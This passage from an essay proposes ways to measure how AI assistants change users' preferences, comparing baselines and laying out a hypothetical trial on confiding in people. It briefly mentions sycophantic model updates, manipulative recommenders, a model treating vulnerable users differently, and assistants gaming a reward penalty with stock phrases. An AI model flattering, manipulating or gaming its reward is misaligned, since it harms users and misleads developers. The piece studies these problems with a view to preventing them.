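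The developer would also need logs from assistants that behave differently from one another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain that learning how people change requires data from enough people in every relevant cognitive state, and the assumption that people in the same state change in the same way. If every user has had a warm assistant, the logs contain little information about how a blunt one would affect users. A similar gap in the data probably explains why Carroll and colleagues' forecasts made manipulative recommenders look too safe.

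Ordinary product tests may not provide these logs. When a company compares two replies to one question, the same person may see a warm reply in the morning and a blunt one in the afternoon. To find out how warm replies change people's preferences over months, the company would have to give each person the same style for that long.

A distance measure is easier to adapt. Suppose 80% of a new assistant's users approve of a certain encouraging reply, compared with 65% of similar people who have used the baseline. The difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of how far the new assistant has changed its users' standards. Carroll and colleagues' measure would count only replies that the new assistant gives, so it would miss a growing dislike of frankness if the assistant never gave frank advice. When people's preferences can't be observed, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices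 people make in a fixed situation. For an assistant, both groups could judge a standard set of reply pairs.

The measure should also compare more than averages. If an assistant made a tenth of its users 27 percentage points more likely to choose encouragement and the rest 3 points less likely, the average would not change. The average preferences in Kanwal and Tran's formula could hide this, and so could a single approval rate. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to treat a small group of vulnerable users differently, so a developer would need to measure preference changes in such groups separately.

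### Three possible baselines

Carroll and colleagues used a random feed as a baseline, but an assistant has no obvious equivalent. Random words would be useless as a reply, and a randomly chosen reply from the same model would usually have the same tone as the model's other replies. There are at least three other possible baselines.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | What it would miss |
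|---|---|---|
| People without the assistant | The total effect of having it | Whether its style, its information or its convenience caused the change, and any effect that also reaches non-users |
| An older model, kept unchanged | The effect of updates since then | Any influence that both models have |
| A deliberately neutral style | The effect of tone | Influence through content and constant availability, and any effect of neutrality itself |

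A group without the assistant comes closest to showing how people would have changed if they hadn't used it, because the group lives through the same events as the users. But its members might use a rival assistant instead. If they turn to friends, as some people did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the comparison includes the friends' influence. Existing users may also have been influenced already, so the group should consist of people who have hardly used an assistant, and these people are getting harder to find.

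An older model is a much more practical baseline because a developer already has one and users still get help, but it may have the same fault. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, the version it restored was reportedly somewhat sycophantic too. Comparing each version only with the one before it is especially risky. If every update moves users' preferences by 2 points and the developer investigates only shifts above 3, ten updates could move them by 20 points without an investigation. Keeping one old model as a permanent baseline avoids this, but after a few years people might dislike it for being less capable.

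For studying flattery, the best comparison is with an assistant that has a neutral style, because it can have the same abilities and give the same facts as the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial used such a comparison. This kind of comparison can't show whether the neutral assistant also changed people, for example by making them feel that AI is cold. Designers would also have to decide what counts as neutral, since a reply that offers no sympathy to a grieving person isn't neutral in the ordinary sense.

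### A case that developers could measure

A developer could start by penalizing one specific change, such as users becoming less willing to take personal problems to other people. In the 28-day trial with ChatGPT, participants could choose both an AI and a human. This matters for a penalty because a user who confides in a chatbot as well as in people has gained an option, while one who stops confiding in people may have lost something.

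Suppose the developer recruits people with little experience of assistants and randomly assigns each of them the new assistant, an older one, a neutral one or none for three months. Everyone then goes two weeks without any assistant. Each participant then has a short conversation with an AI and another with a trained volunteer, so that everyone knows what both are like. When they next want to discuss a personal problem, they can choose either without waiting.

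Suppose 70% of the group without an assistant choose the human, compared with 66% of the neutral group, 63% of the group with the older model and 58% of the group with the new one. The new assistant then reduces the share by 12 points compared with no assistant, 8 compared with the neutral one and 5 compared with the older model. A developer who used only the older model as a baseline would miss 7 of the 12 points. Detecting the 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 1,500 people in each group.

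The company couldn't run this experiment for every update, but it could use the results to train a model that predicts from people's conversations how much interest in human support they lose. It could then subtract that prediction from the assistant's reward. The assistant might learn to satisfy the predictor without helping anyone, perhaps by ending every reply with "have you talked to a friend about this?", much as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often. So the company would have to repeat the experiment from time to time with people who had used an assistant trained with this penalty.

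The developer would also have to decide whose loss of interest to count. A man whose relatives mock him may be glad to confide in them less. The developer could ask participants at the start whether they want to rely less on other people, and exclude those who say yes from the count. Others will say no but approve of the change three months later. Asking them again after the two weeks without an assistant would exclude approval that depends on daily use. Some would still approve, and the developer would have to choose between their earlier and later answers.
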